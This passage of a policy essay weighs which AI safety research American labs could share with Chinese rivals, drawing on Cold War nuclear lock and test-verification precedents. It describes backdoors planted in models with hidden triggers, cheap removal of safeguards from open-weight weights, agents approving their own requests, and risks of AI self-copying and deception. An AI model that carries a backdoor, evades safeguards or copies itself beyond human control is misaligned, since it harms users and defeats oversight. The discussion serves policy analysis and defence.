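| EUV machines, from 2019 | no | sales, mainly ASML's | at least seven years |

### China's AI partnerships

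China is also building relationships through AI. Asia Times reported that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A year earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai.

Nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union started the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and its members have tested models together. China was not a founding member, partly because it had no comparable national institute at the time and not only because of a refusal to collaborate.

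If China is left out, its regulators and labs will still test models, but the two sides may well measure the same danger differently. If a model passes a Chinese test but would fail an American one, neither government can rely on the other's results, and the 28 partner countries may follow the Chinese version. A smaller group, however, can discuss dangerous details more freely. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain information that no one should circulate widely.

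It is too early to say that these partnerships have reduced American influence. The number of partners is weak evidence of whether they will use Chinese models, tests or rules. China also had its own reasons to seek the partnerships, as it did to build a space station. Asia Times reports a view common in China that further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The lithography case partly supports that view, but it also suggests that self-sufficiency can take a very long time.

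### Chinese models in American companies

The evidence of Chinese influence is better inside the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems. American developers offered no downloadable model as good at a similar price.

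Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. They help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has used 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

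Companies that want a model they can download and change have turned to China, partly because the leading American labs keep their best models closed. This refusal applies to every customer, like the satellite rule of 1999, and American labs have probably lost some users because of it. The committees say that Chinese developers also benefit from state support and from distilling American models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who thinks that China promotes open models because it is weaker at the most advanced ones.

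The influence this gives China is less clear. The committees compare the models to network equipment from Huawei, which spread through the United States before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash said replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, and a company can keep running a downloaded model even if the developer changes the terms.

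Companies that need newer versions of Chinese models are more exposed to restrictions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Developers also decide how their models behave, and customers may not notice all the effects. This gives Chinese developers some influence over foreign users, though less than Huawei had.

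The committees want the United States to build its own open-weight models. That could win users back, but it conflicts with protecting weights, because Chinese labs can download any model that American companies can. An American lab would give away least by publishing a model that is better than the Chinese open models for business use but contains no method that Chinese labs lack. This may be hard to do, since a clearly better model often depends on better methods.

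Refusing to share a safety technique that Chinese labs would soon develop anyway would protect little, and now that American companies build products on Qwen and Kimi, it would leave American users with less safe models in the meantime. But the committees report that someone can strip the safeguards from one leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so sharing techniques that are easy to remove would help less than the labs might hope.

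### Do talks bring influence?

Some doubt that the United States would gain much influence by cooperating. Cheng argues that cooperation in space usually follows better relations rather than causing them. He points out that the International Space Station came about only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He also notes that Chinese ships and aircraft have continued to operate dangerously even though China and the United States have agreed rules for encounters at sea. China's space programme is unusually secretive, and Cheng sees no sign that more contact would make it less so.

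Hart's counterexample is the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The mission shows that rivals can work together on a difficult technical task, but it came during a thaw in the Cold War and did not stop relations from worsening again by the end of the decade. So it fits Cheng's argument at least as well as Hart's.

Talks about AI also have a poor record. Just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) said that recent US-China talks had "yielded little other than frustration". It still recommended building channels that both sides might need later. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia, quoted by Asia Times, expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because the United States would not compromise on technology or export controls.

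The case for talking is stronger if the aim is to learn about China rather than change it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who said dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. The satellite case supports her view, since American officials found they knew less about other countries' programmes once buyers avoided American parts. But Chu also spoke of finding Chinese weaknesses and exploiting them. Chinese officials who expect that will say less, and they can use the same meetings to study American labs.

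Even without talks, Americans learn a good deal from the models and technical reports that Chinese labs publish. But they cannot download the models that Chinese labs keep closed, or see the tests those labs run before a release and the failures they never announce. Chinese labs can see even less of what happens inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

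## How did nuclear rivals share safety technology?

During the Cold War, the United States wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be hard to fire without permission, even as it prepared to fight the Soviet Union. So in the 1960s it told the Soviets how it locked its own weapons. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. But the United States later refused to share its lock technology with China and Pakistan.

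### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States wanted these locks because it kept many weapons at its European allies' bases. Officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, an American research organisation. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to those allies until there were plans to fit locks. He decided in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) to buy locks for every weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

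The early locks were little more than switches that blocked the arming circuit until someone entered a short code. Later ones had longer codes and could disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. They were also built so deep into the weapon that a thief could not easily bypass them. This made them much more secure, but an engineer could no longer explain the lock fully without explaining some of the weapon.

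In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. He gave no designs, and Soviet engineers did not need any because they could build their own locks once they knew that it was possible and worthwhile. They would probably not have used an American device in a Soviet warhead. The Soviet Union later locked its weapons, though it is unclear how much the American hints contributed.

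### Why China and Pakistan did not get the same help

China asked the United States about its nuclear weapon locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration turned it down. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered sharing the locks with Pakistan and decided against it. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that both administrations feared revealing too much about American weapons. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, including helicopters, detection equipment and training.

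Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compared these cases with the Soviet one in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that sharing a safety technology requires more trust when the technology is more complex. A simple lock can be described in a speech. To pass on a complex one, experts have to work together closely enough to share tacit knowledge, and each side has to trust the other not to use the meetings to collect secrets. That trust usually comes from earlier contact between the same experts. By the 1990s the locks were complex, and American weapons scientists had little history of working with their colleagues in China or Pakistan.

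Russia is a useful comparison because American scientists had already worked with Russian ones for several years when the two governments agreed, in 1994, to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. *Doomed to Cooperate*, a book of recollections by American and Russian weapons scientists, quotes a participant who had previously vetted joint projects at an international science centre. He said he could tell immediately which projects were possible, and that work on warhead safety was important and "not too sensitive". Someone without that experience might have had to refuse anything that looked doubtful.

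There are other explanations for the refusals. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and American lawyers thought that supplying locks might break it. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off. The treaty did not bar the United States from helping China, which it recognises as a nuclear power, so the Chinese case is better evidence for Ding's argument. Russia also differed from China in ways unrelated to scientists, since it was no longer an enemy and Americans feared that its weapons would be stolen.

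RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says earlier contact also helped in the Soviet case, and concludes that Americans should start meeting Chinese AI specialists well before they need anything from them. This advice is sensible for complex techniques but matters less for simple ones that can be explained publicly, as McNaughton did in a speech anyone could read.

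### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. By 1988 neither had ratified it, because the United States said it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough. It relied on seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The State Department estimated that a 150-kiloton explosion could register as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*).

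The Reagan administration wanted to measure the explosions from close by. Its method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in or beside the hole that held the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and a faster shock wave meant a bigger explosion. Soviet officials considered seismic measurement good enough, and it did not require foreigners at their test site.

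The United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country exploded one device at its own site while the other measured it. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The visitors placed cables in the main hole and in a second one drilled nearby. The explosion destroyed switches along the Soviet cable one after another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests*. Both countries also recorded the explosions at their own distant seismic stations.

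This took a lot of preparation. Twenty specialists from each side toured the other's site in January 1988, and the agreement they worked under ran to 105 pages. American specialists started work at Semipalatinsk in April and drilled two holes about 650 metres deep, according to a Soviet newspaper report translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988). By September the American delegation had 46 members.

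The experiment limited what the visitors could learn in several ways:

- **They measured only the size of the explosion.** Chemical analysis of the debris would also have given the size, but it can reveal how a weapon was designed.
- **Neither country handed over a device.** The Soviets had first suggested that each side supply the one exploded at the other's site, so that the visitors would know its expected force. Instead, both sides agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the main hole as the true figure.
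- **The American equipment ignored sensitive signals.** A nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, which the cables pick up and which reveals a good deal about the weapon. The Americans designed their recorders not to measure it. Lamb noted that they could demand the same of Soviet equipment, or have the recorders enclosed in metal cages that block such signals.

The visitors could still watch the preparations for weeks. American officials had studied this risk beforehand and decided they could accept it.

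After the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of its cable method (Reagan Library, 1988). For the Nevada test, however, press reports cited by Lamb put the expected force at about 140 kilotons, and the American seismic network gave a similar figure. The two American cable readings were just over 150 and just over 160 kilotons. If the true figure was 140 and the method was as accurate as the State Department said, there was only about a one in 300 chance of readings that high. The cable method was therefore not clearly better than seismic monitoring, though it was more intrusive.

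The experiment nevertheless helped to end the dispute, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Los Alamos National Laboratory traces its later work with Russian weapons scientists to the experiment. Both accounts come from participants, who tend to think well of such projects. Relations were also already improving under Mikhail Gorbachev, so some of that later work might have happened anyway.

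The United States rejected a joint experiment that the Soviets proposed for detecting nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships from a distance, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*. The State Department said that shielding could defeat the sensor and that the United States would learn nothing new from the test.

### When inspection reveals too much

Most rivals never get as far as the two superpowers did in 1988. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promises, but if it reveals too much, the inspecting country may use what it learns in an attack or an arms race.

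Their model can be reduced to a comparison between what a country gains by cheating and what it loses if the other side finds out. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter secret arming if

*[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds before anyone can react, and *m* is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the agreement, *G* the gain from a successful programme, and *k* the programme's cost. The other side always learns of a success, because a country has to reveal its new weapons to benefit from them.

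Suppose a programme costs 2 units, has a 20 percent chance of success and would bring a gain of 50. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 50 − 2, or 8 units. If the agreement is worth 10, the other side must find out at least 80 percent of the time. The 20 percent of programmes that succeed count towards that, so monitoring has to catch 60 of the remaining 80, or three in four. If spies and satellites can do that, the two countries need no inspections. If they can't, inspectors must make up the difference without learning anything too damaging. If inspections become dangerous at a detection rate of 60 percent, no agreement is possible, even though both countries would be better off with one.

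Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors in the years before the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory, so proper inspections would have shown the United States how to reach him while it was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it still had something to hide.

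Inspections can sometimes be designed to check compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The treaty signed in 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the building was of a banned type without learning the details of permitted ones.

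The trade-off is milder when there are few other secrets near what is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a country had complied, but each side would have to believe that the other could not bribe or infiltrate it. Better sensors can also make inspections unnecessary, as satellites did for missiles in fixed silos.

AI labs are hard to inspect because the servers that would show whether a lab had trained a banned model also hold its weights, training code and records of failed experiments. An AI agreement would need something like the factory sensor, which measures one thing and records nothing else. Voluntary safety cooperation is easier because neither side has to verify that the other is not cheating, and each can stop before it reveals too much.

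### Do safer weapons encourage riskier use?

American officials had another reason for refusing to give Pakistan locks for its weapons. RAND reports that they feared its generals would keep more weapons ready to use if they were confident no one could fire one without permission. Pakistan is widely believed to have stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, a crude but good safeguard that the generals might have given up if they had locks.

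Kennedy's decisions give this worry some support. He held weapons back from Europe while they lacked locks, and his 1962 order covered weapons still "to be dispersed" as well as those already there. The American stockpile in Europe kept growing, reaching about 7,000 weapons by the end of the decade. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also made it easier to justify keeping so many abroad. NATO's military plans called for a large stockpile anyway, so it is hard to say how many of those weapons would have stayed in the United States without locks.

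Pakistan's experience suggests the opposite. Its officials say it developed its own code locks despite the refusal. In 2011 it began testing a short-range battlefield missile, mainly because it feared a sudden attack by the Indian army. In a crisis, the missile would probably have to be armed close to the front. Fear of India probably affected Pakistan's readiness more than the quality of its locks did.

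RAND compares AI safety techniques to "seatbelts and brakes" that could help Chinese organisations drive faster. It warns that China might use somewhat safer but still unreliable systems in its armed forces, where they could set off a crisis, or in civilian settings where an accident could spread beyond China's borders.

Whether a safety technique does more good than harm depends on how much it changes people's behaviour. Suppose an AI agent causes damage in one task out of 1,000, and a new technique cuts that to one in 10,000. If its owner then gives it three times as many tasks, total damage still falls by 70 percent. Total damage rises only if the owner gives the agent more than ten times as many tasks, or trusts it with work where each mistake does far more damage. The second is the bigger danger, because a single failure in a missile-warning system could do more harm than any number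 of deleted files.

For actual seatbelts, the effect seems to be small. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seatbelt laws in 2003, they found that the laws had saved lives, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. Drivers are a loose comparison, though, because most have no rival who gains when they slow down.

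Poor safety does not seem to be holding back commercial use of Chinese AI models. People download them in huge numbers even though testers have found their safeguards weak, so better safeguards would probably prevent more harm than they caused. The worry that safety work will speed up adoption is more serious for armed forces, because a commander who can't rely on a system has a strong reason not to use it. An American lab should therefore be more careful about sharing techniques that make a model dependable in any task than about sharing those that only limit the damage when it fails.

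### Which AI safety measures are simple enough to share?

A lab could describe some AI safety measures as briefly and safely as McNaughton described the early locks. Other measures are harder to share safely because they are tied to the model as closely as the later locks were to the warhead.

| Safety measure | What a lab would have to explain | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any copying of the weights | the rule | early lock |
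| An AI agent needs a person's approval before it deletes data or spends money | which actions need approval | early lock |
| Activity logs sit where the agent cannot change them | how to separate the two systems | early lock |
| A separate filter blocks dangerous requests | the idea, and perhaps examples that are dangerous in themselves | in between |
| Training stops a model from deceiving its users | data, order of training and failed attempts | later lock |
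| Researchers look inside a model for signs of deception | parts of the model's design, and much tacit knowledge | later lock |

An American lab could publish the first three now and lose almost nothing. Chinese labs already know most of these ideas, so the benefit would come mainly from showing them that a leading competitor thinks the ideas are worth the effort. McNaughton did something similar when he told the Soviets in a speech that the United States was locking its own weapons.

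A lock also has to suit the people who use it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that in the 1970s the air force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. An AI company in a hurry could similarly weaken its safeguards by letting its AI agents approve their own requests.

RAND considers it safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss matters such as risk management, incident reporting and which abilities should count as too dangerous. That would reveal little, but it would leave out the measures that open-weight models need most. Approval rules, separate logs and filters sit outside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them without these protections. Only safeguards trained into the model remain after download, and users can often remove those easily. Making them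 hard to remove is a problem more like designing the later, complex locks for nuclear weapons, which the United States shared only with scientists it had known for years.

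## Which safety research can be shared without making a rival's models stronger?

Labs can share a rule that an AI agent must ask before deleting data, because the rule reveals nothing about how to build a model. Research on the model itself is riskier to share, because methods that make a model behave better often make it more useful too, which is why specialists call them dual-use.

### How safety work raises capability

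Training on human feedback is the best-known dual-use method. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how Anthropic used it. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. Some asked for help with everyday tasks and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained the assistant to give answers that the second model rated highly.

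The assistant became much less harmful. The larger versions, with 13 and 52 billion weights, also did better on most standard tests of language and knowledge, although smaller versions did worse. Versions already trained on code got better at programming, presumably because they had learned to follow instructions.

Training a model on people's choices between answers rewards skill as well as good behaviour, because people tend to prefer answers that are correct and do what they asked. A rival that learned the method could use it to build a more useful model and skip the safety part. Anthropic collected choices about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and models trained only to be helpful were far easier to talk into harmful answers than models trained on both. Anthropic still published the method and its helpfulness data. Secrecy would have protected little, because OpenAI had just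 described a similar method.

Interpretability researchers study what a model's internal parts do. One aim is to show that a model is safe enough for its intended use. But RAND warned in 2025 that discoveries in this field had in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which particularly help developers who are short of chips, such as those in China. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used interpretability to make an Alibaba model cheaper to run on long documents.

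A language model normally compares each word of a document with all the earlier words, so doubling the document's length roughly quadruples this work. Another method uses less computation by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text so far, but the summary loses details. The model makes its comparisons in many small units called attention heads, and the Alibaba engineers wanted to know which heads could switch to the summary method.

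1. They gave the model a question that it answered correctly, then a slightly changed version with a different answer.
2. They ran the first question again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the second.
3. If the model became much less sure of the right answer, that head was important for finding information.
4. They kept full comparison for the important heads, switched the others to the cheaper method and retrained the model.

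The new design used full comparison in only about one head in eight, but handled long documents as well as a design that used it in a quarter of its layers. The new design did not make the model safer. The engineers worked with a small model of 1.7 billion weights, so the largest models may benefit less. They didn't need private help from an American lab because other researchers had already published the technique of swapping outputs.

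Even a test can be dual-use. RAND points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint safety work. It could advance AI everywhere, including abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. It could help the rival more than one's own country. It could expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its computer networks. It could also give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They rate four kinds of work as follows.

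| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

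Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule on when to stop training a dangerous model. They are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification means checking a developer's claim, for example about how much computing power it used. The two sides can agree beforehand on what to check, so the check need not reveal much else.

Evaluation is riskier to share because testers try to discover something new about a model, and the best testers know how to bring out its full ability. People could also use shared infrastructure, meaning computers and software, to build stronger models.

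On every risk, protocols do at least as well as verification, verification at least as well as evaluation, and evaluation at least as well as infrastructure. The order therefore holds whichever risk worries a government most. Anyone who rejects it has to dispute the ratings, which are expert judgements rather than measurements.

The rating for verification is the easiest to dispute, because it suits research on verification methods better than the use of those methods. American scientists worked for months at the Soviet test site in 1988 to measure one explosion, and inspectors in an AI data centre could learn a lot about its chips and security. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this and mention devices that would not need details of the chips. They also warn that one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built system and use it to fake compliance. They propose developing the system in public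 and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The categories are also broad. Inspect, the British government's free software for running tests, counts as infrastructure, and so does a shared computing cluster that someone could use to train a dangerous model. A test for biased answers reveals far less than a test for help with biological weapons. A lab should therefore ask the four questions about each project rather than rely on its category.

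The ranking has two larger gaps. It leaves out training methods and interpretability, which would probably do worse than anything in the table on the first two questions, and it rates the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. Protocols are safe to share partly because labs learn so little from them, although sharing one could still lead a lab to run tests it already knows how to run.

### Should the two sides avoid technical subjects?

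RAND advises keeping to non-technical subjects, which is consistent with the low risk of sharing protocols. It suggests that the two countries discuss risk management, incident reporting, and how to set up and run a government safety institute. RAND thinks the United States may have more to learn from China on these subjects than on technical safety, where American researchers are ahead.

Sheehan sees technical exchange as one of the main benefits of talking, and thinks the most useful subject would be how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Sheehan calls such discussions "delicate but doable", and would move to broader testing approaches if the details proved too risky. Some future safety breakthroughs may also come from China, and Americans who avoided the subject could miss them.

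The better choice depends partly on what is holding Chinese labs back. People interviewed for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, said the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites figures from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. If the main problem is a lack of interest, sharing better methods will achieve little, and talks about when and why to test make more sense.

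But several of the people Asia Society spoke to also argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for testing. A way to run safety tests with less computing power would help, and it is a technical subject. RAND's advice is a sensible starting point for officials who cannot judge the details, but it is too cautious for a narrow technique that specialists have checked against all four risks.

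A common argument for sharing is that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually find most of the same results. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a strong reason to withhold methods that mainly raise capability. But when a method mainly improves safety, the delay is a reason to share it, because the rival's models will be less safe until the rival finds it.

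If a method prevents many accidents and barely makes models more capable, withholding it from Chinese labs that would find it in six months gains almost no lead and allows half a year of avoidable accidents. Withholding a method that halves the cost of training but prevents few accidents protects a real advantage, even if Chinese labs would find it just as soon.

### Do safety and capability rise together?

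Sheehan's rule of thumb favours techniques that add much more safety than capability, so using it requires a way to measure both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the two across 26 chat models. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into the single score that best captured the differences between the models. They then measured the correlation between the models' rankings on this score and on safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

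| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people or AI judges prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Being as confident as its accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
| Resisting tricks written by people to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
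| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A lab deciding what to share could also be misled, because a method that raises scores on tests of moral knowledge or truthfulness may simply make the model more capable.

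Comparing different models can't show what a single technique does. For example, more capable models have much more knowledge useful for weapons, but a technique that removes this knowledge would not make a model stronger. To measure a technique's effect, a lab has to train two copies of the same model, one with the technique and one without, and test both for safety and capability.

Later work shows that some of these correlations are fragile. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to complete more of the harmful tasks they were given. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 with those seven models, but 0.02 with 18. The choice of score also matters. On one well-known test, a program that labelled everything unsafe would have beaten five of 21 models.

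Safety tests may not measure what their names suggest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with similar stated aims often ranked the models differently. One popular bias test agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

Some apparent gains in safety are gains in skill. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examines plans that AI models made for robots. Larger open models produced safe plans more often, mainly because more of their plans worked. Suppose the share of plans that work rises from 40 to 80 percent, and half of the working plans are safe before and after. The share of all plans that are both safe and working doubles from 20 to 40 percent, even though a working plan is no more likely to be safe.

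More capable models are not reliably safer. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the larger Gemini 2.5 model flattered users more than the smaller one, but the larger Gemini 3.0 model flattered them slightly less than its smaller counterpart. This reversal suggests that training choices matter as well as size, and *aiXamine* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about safety more generally.

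This helps to identify what is worth sharing. If a problem disappears as models grow, a rival will solve it without help. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to measure how the effort needed to fix a problem changes with the size of the model, using the formula

*B = a × N^α*

The effort *B* needed to reach a fixed safety target can be written as *B* = *aN*^*α*, where *N* is the size of the model and *a* is a constant. If *α* is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale found an *α* of 0.60 for defending one family of models against attacks, so a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort. For correcting false answers in another family, *α* was about zero. For excessive agreement with users, the results were too uncertain to classify.

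These experiments used models of at most 72 billion weights, far smaller than Kimi K3, and Canale argues that small models can make the problem look easier than it will be for large ones. The figures therefore can't establish which problems will persist, but they do suggest that a lab should assess this separately for each risk.

### What is already public

Much safety research already crosses the border in published papers, some co-written by American and Chinese authors. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models. Thorbecke reports that monthly output rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The subjects include safer protein models and the risk that AI agents will copy themselves, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Paper counts do not show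 how good the research is or whether the companies that build the models use it.

Researchers from the two countries have also written documents together. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes several:

- In March 2024, a meeting in Beijing agreed on five "red lines" for AI, one of which was that systems should not copy themselves without human control.
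- In August 2024, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.
- In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. Its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.

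China Focus argues that this work survived a freeze in official relations because private foundations paid for much of it and neither government had to approve it. The documents also revealed very little, since a shared definition or list of priorities helps people understand each other but does not explain how to train a safer model. China Focus adds that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the government's.

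### What would a private exchange add?

A private exchange could add warnings about particular models, accounts of failed experiments, and answers to questions that a paper leaves open. Warnings may be the most useful for the least risk. For example, a warning could identify the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Canale planted a backdoor in models of five sizes. Training aimed at the known trigger removed the backdoor with no more than 256 examples, but general safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five sizes.

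A lab that found such a trigger in a rival's model could therefore help the rival fix it by sending one short message, which would reveal almost nothing about the lab's own training methods.

Failed experiments are more sensitive because a list of safety methods that did not work could save a Chinese lab months of computing time, which it could spend on making its models more capable. A complex safety method may be hard to copy without help from someone who has made it work, as the gas laser was, but that person's answers to questions are hard to control in advance. Private work may also require checks against sanctions and export control lists.

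An American lab could start with warnings and publish any finding that is safe for everyone to read. Publication reaches all Chinese developers at once, whereas a private arrangement with one of them leaves out the rest.

### Sorting results by danger

An American lab could ask how much a result would improve safety, and what a rival or an attacker could do with it, before deciding whether to publish it, share it under conditions or withhold it. The five examples below are invented.

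| Result | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code that proves how much computing power a training run used | Publish | It reveals little about the model, and outsiders can check the code for hidden flaws |
| Evidence that a popular safety test rewards calling everything unsafe | Publish | Everyone gets better tests, and nobody gets a stronger model |
| The trigger for a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model | Share under conditions | The developer needs it for a fix, but attackers could use it on copies that people have already downloaded |
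| A way to make safeguards harder to remove from downloaded weights | Share under conditions | It protects users everywhere, but attackers could study it for weaknesses |
| A training method that cuts deception by 30 percent and raises scores on software tasks by 10 percent | Withhold for now | A rival could use it mainly to build a stronger programming model |

The lab should tell the Chinese developer and the largest American users about the backdoor at the same time. Otherwise someone in China could use the trigger against American companies before those companies knew about it. Once most users have a corrected model, the lab can publish the details.

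Before publishing a safeguard, the lab could let a few developers and outside testers try to defeat it, on condition that they keep the method confidential. If they fail, the lab could publish the method for open-weight developers in both countries to use.

The training method is the hardest case, because withholding it leaves Chinese models more deceptive than they need to be. The lab could publish its test for deception, so that Chinese developers could check their own models, and review its decision to withhold the method after six months. If the method raised software scores by only 1 percent, the lab should share it.

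## Can each side test the other's models without obtaining them?

A lab can test a rival's models and report the results, or let the rival test its own models, without sharing its training methods. Neither requires a copy of the weights, because testers can query a model over the internet as customers do. American testers already examine most Chinese models without asking permission, since the weights are public. To examine the best American models, Chinese testers need access that American companies or the US government can refuse.

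### Questions, methods, results and access

In an evaluation exchange, labs could share test questions, elicitation methods, results or access to a model. A lab can share any of these without the others.

| What a lab shares | What the other side could learn | How to reveal less |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | which dangers worry the tester, and sometimes dangerous facts | describe the test and give harmless examples |
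| Elicitation methods | how to get better work out of any model | state the effort and tools used, but not the technique |
| Results | where a model is strong and where its safeguards fail | report broad levels, and fix flaws before naming them |
| Access to the model | answers that could train another model | limit and record the queries |

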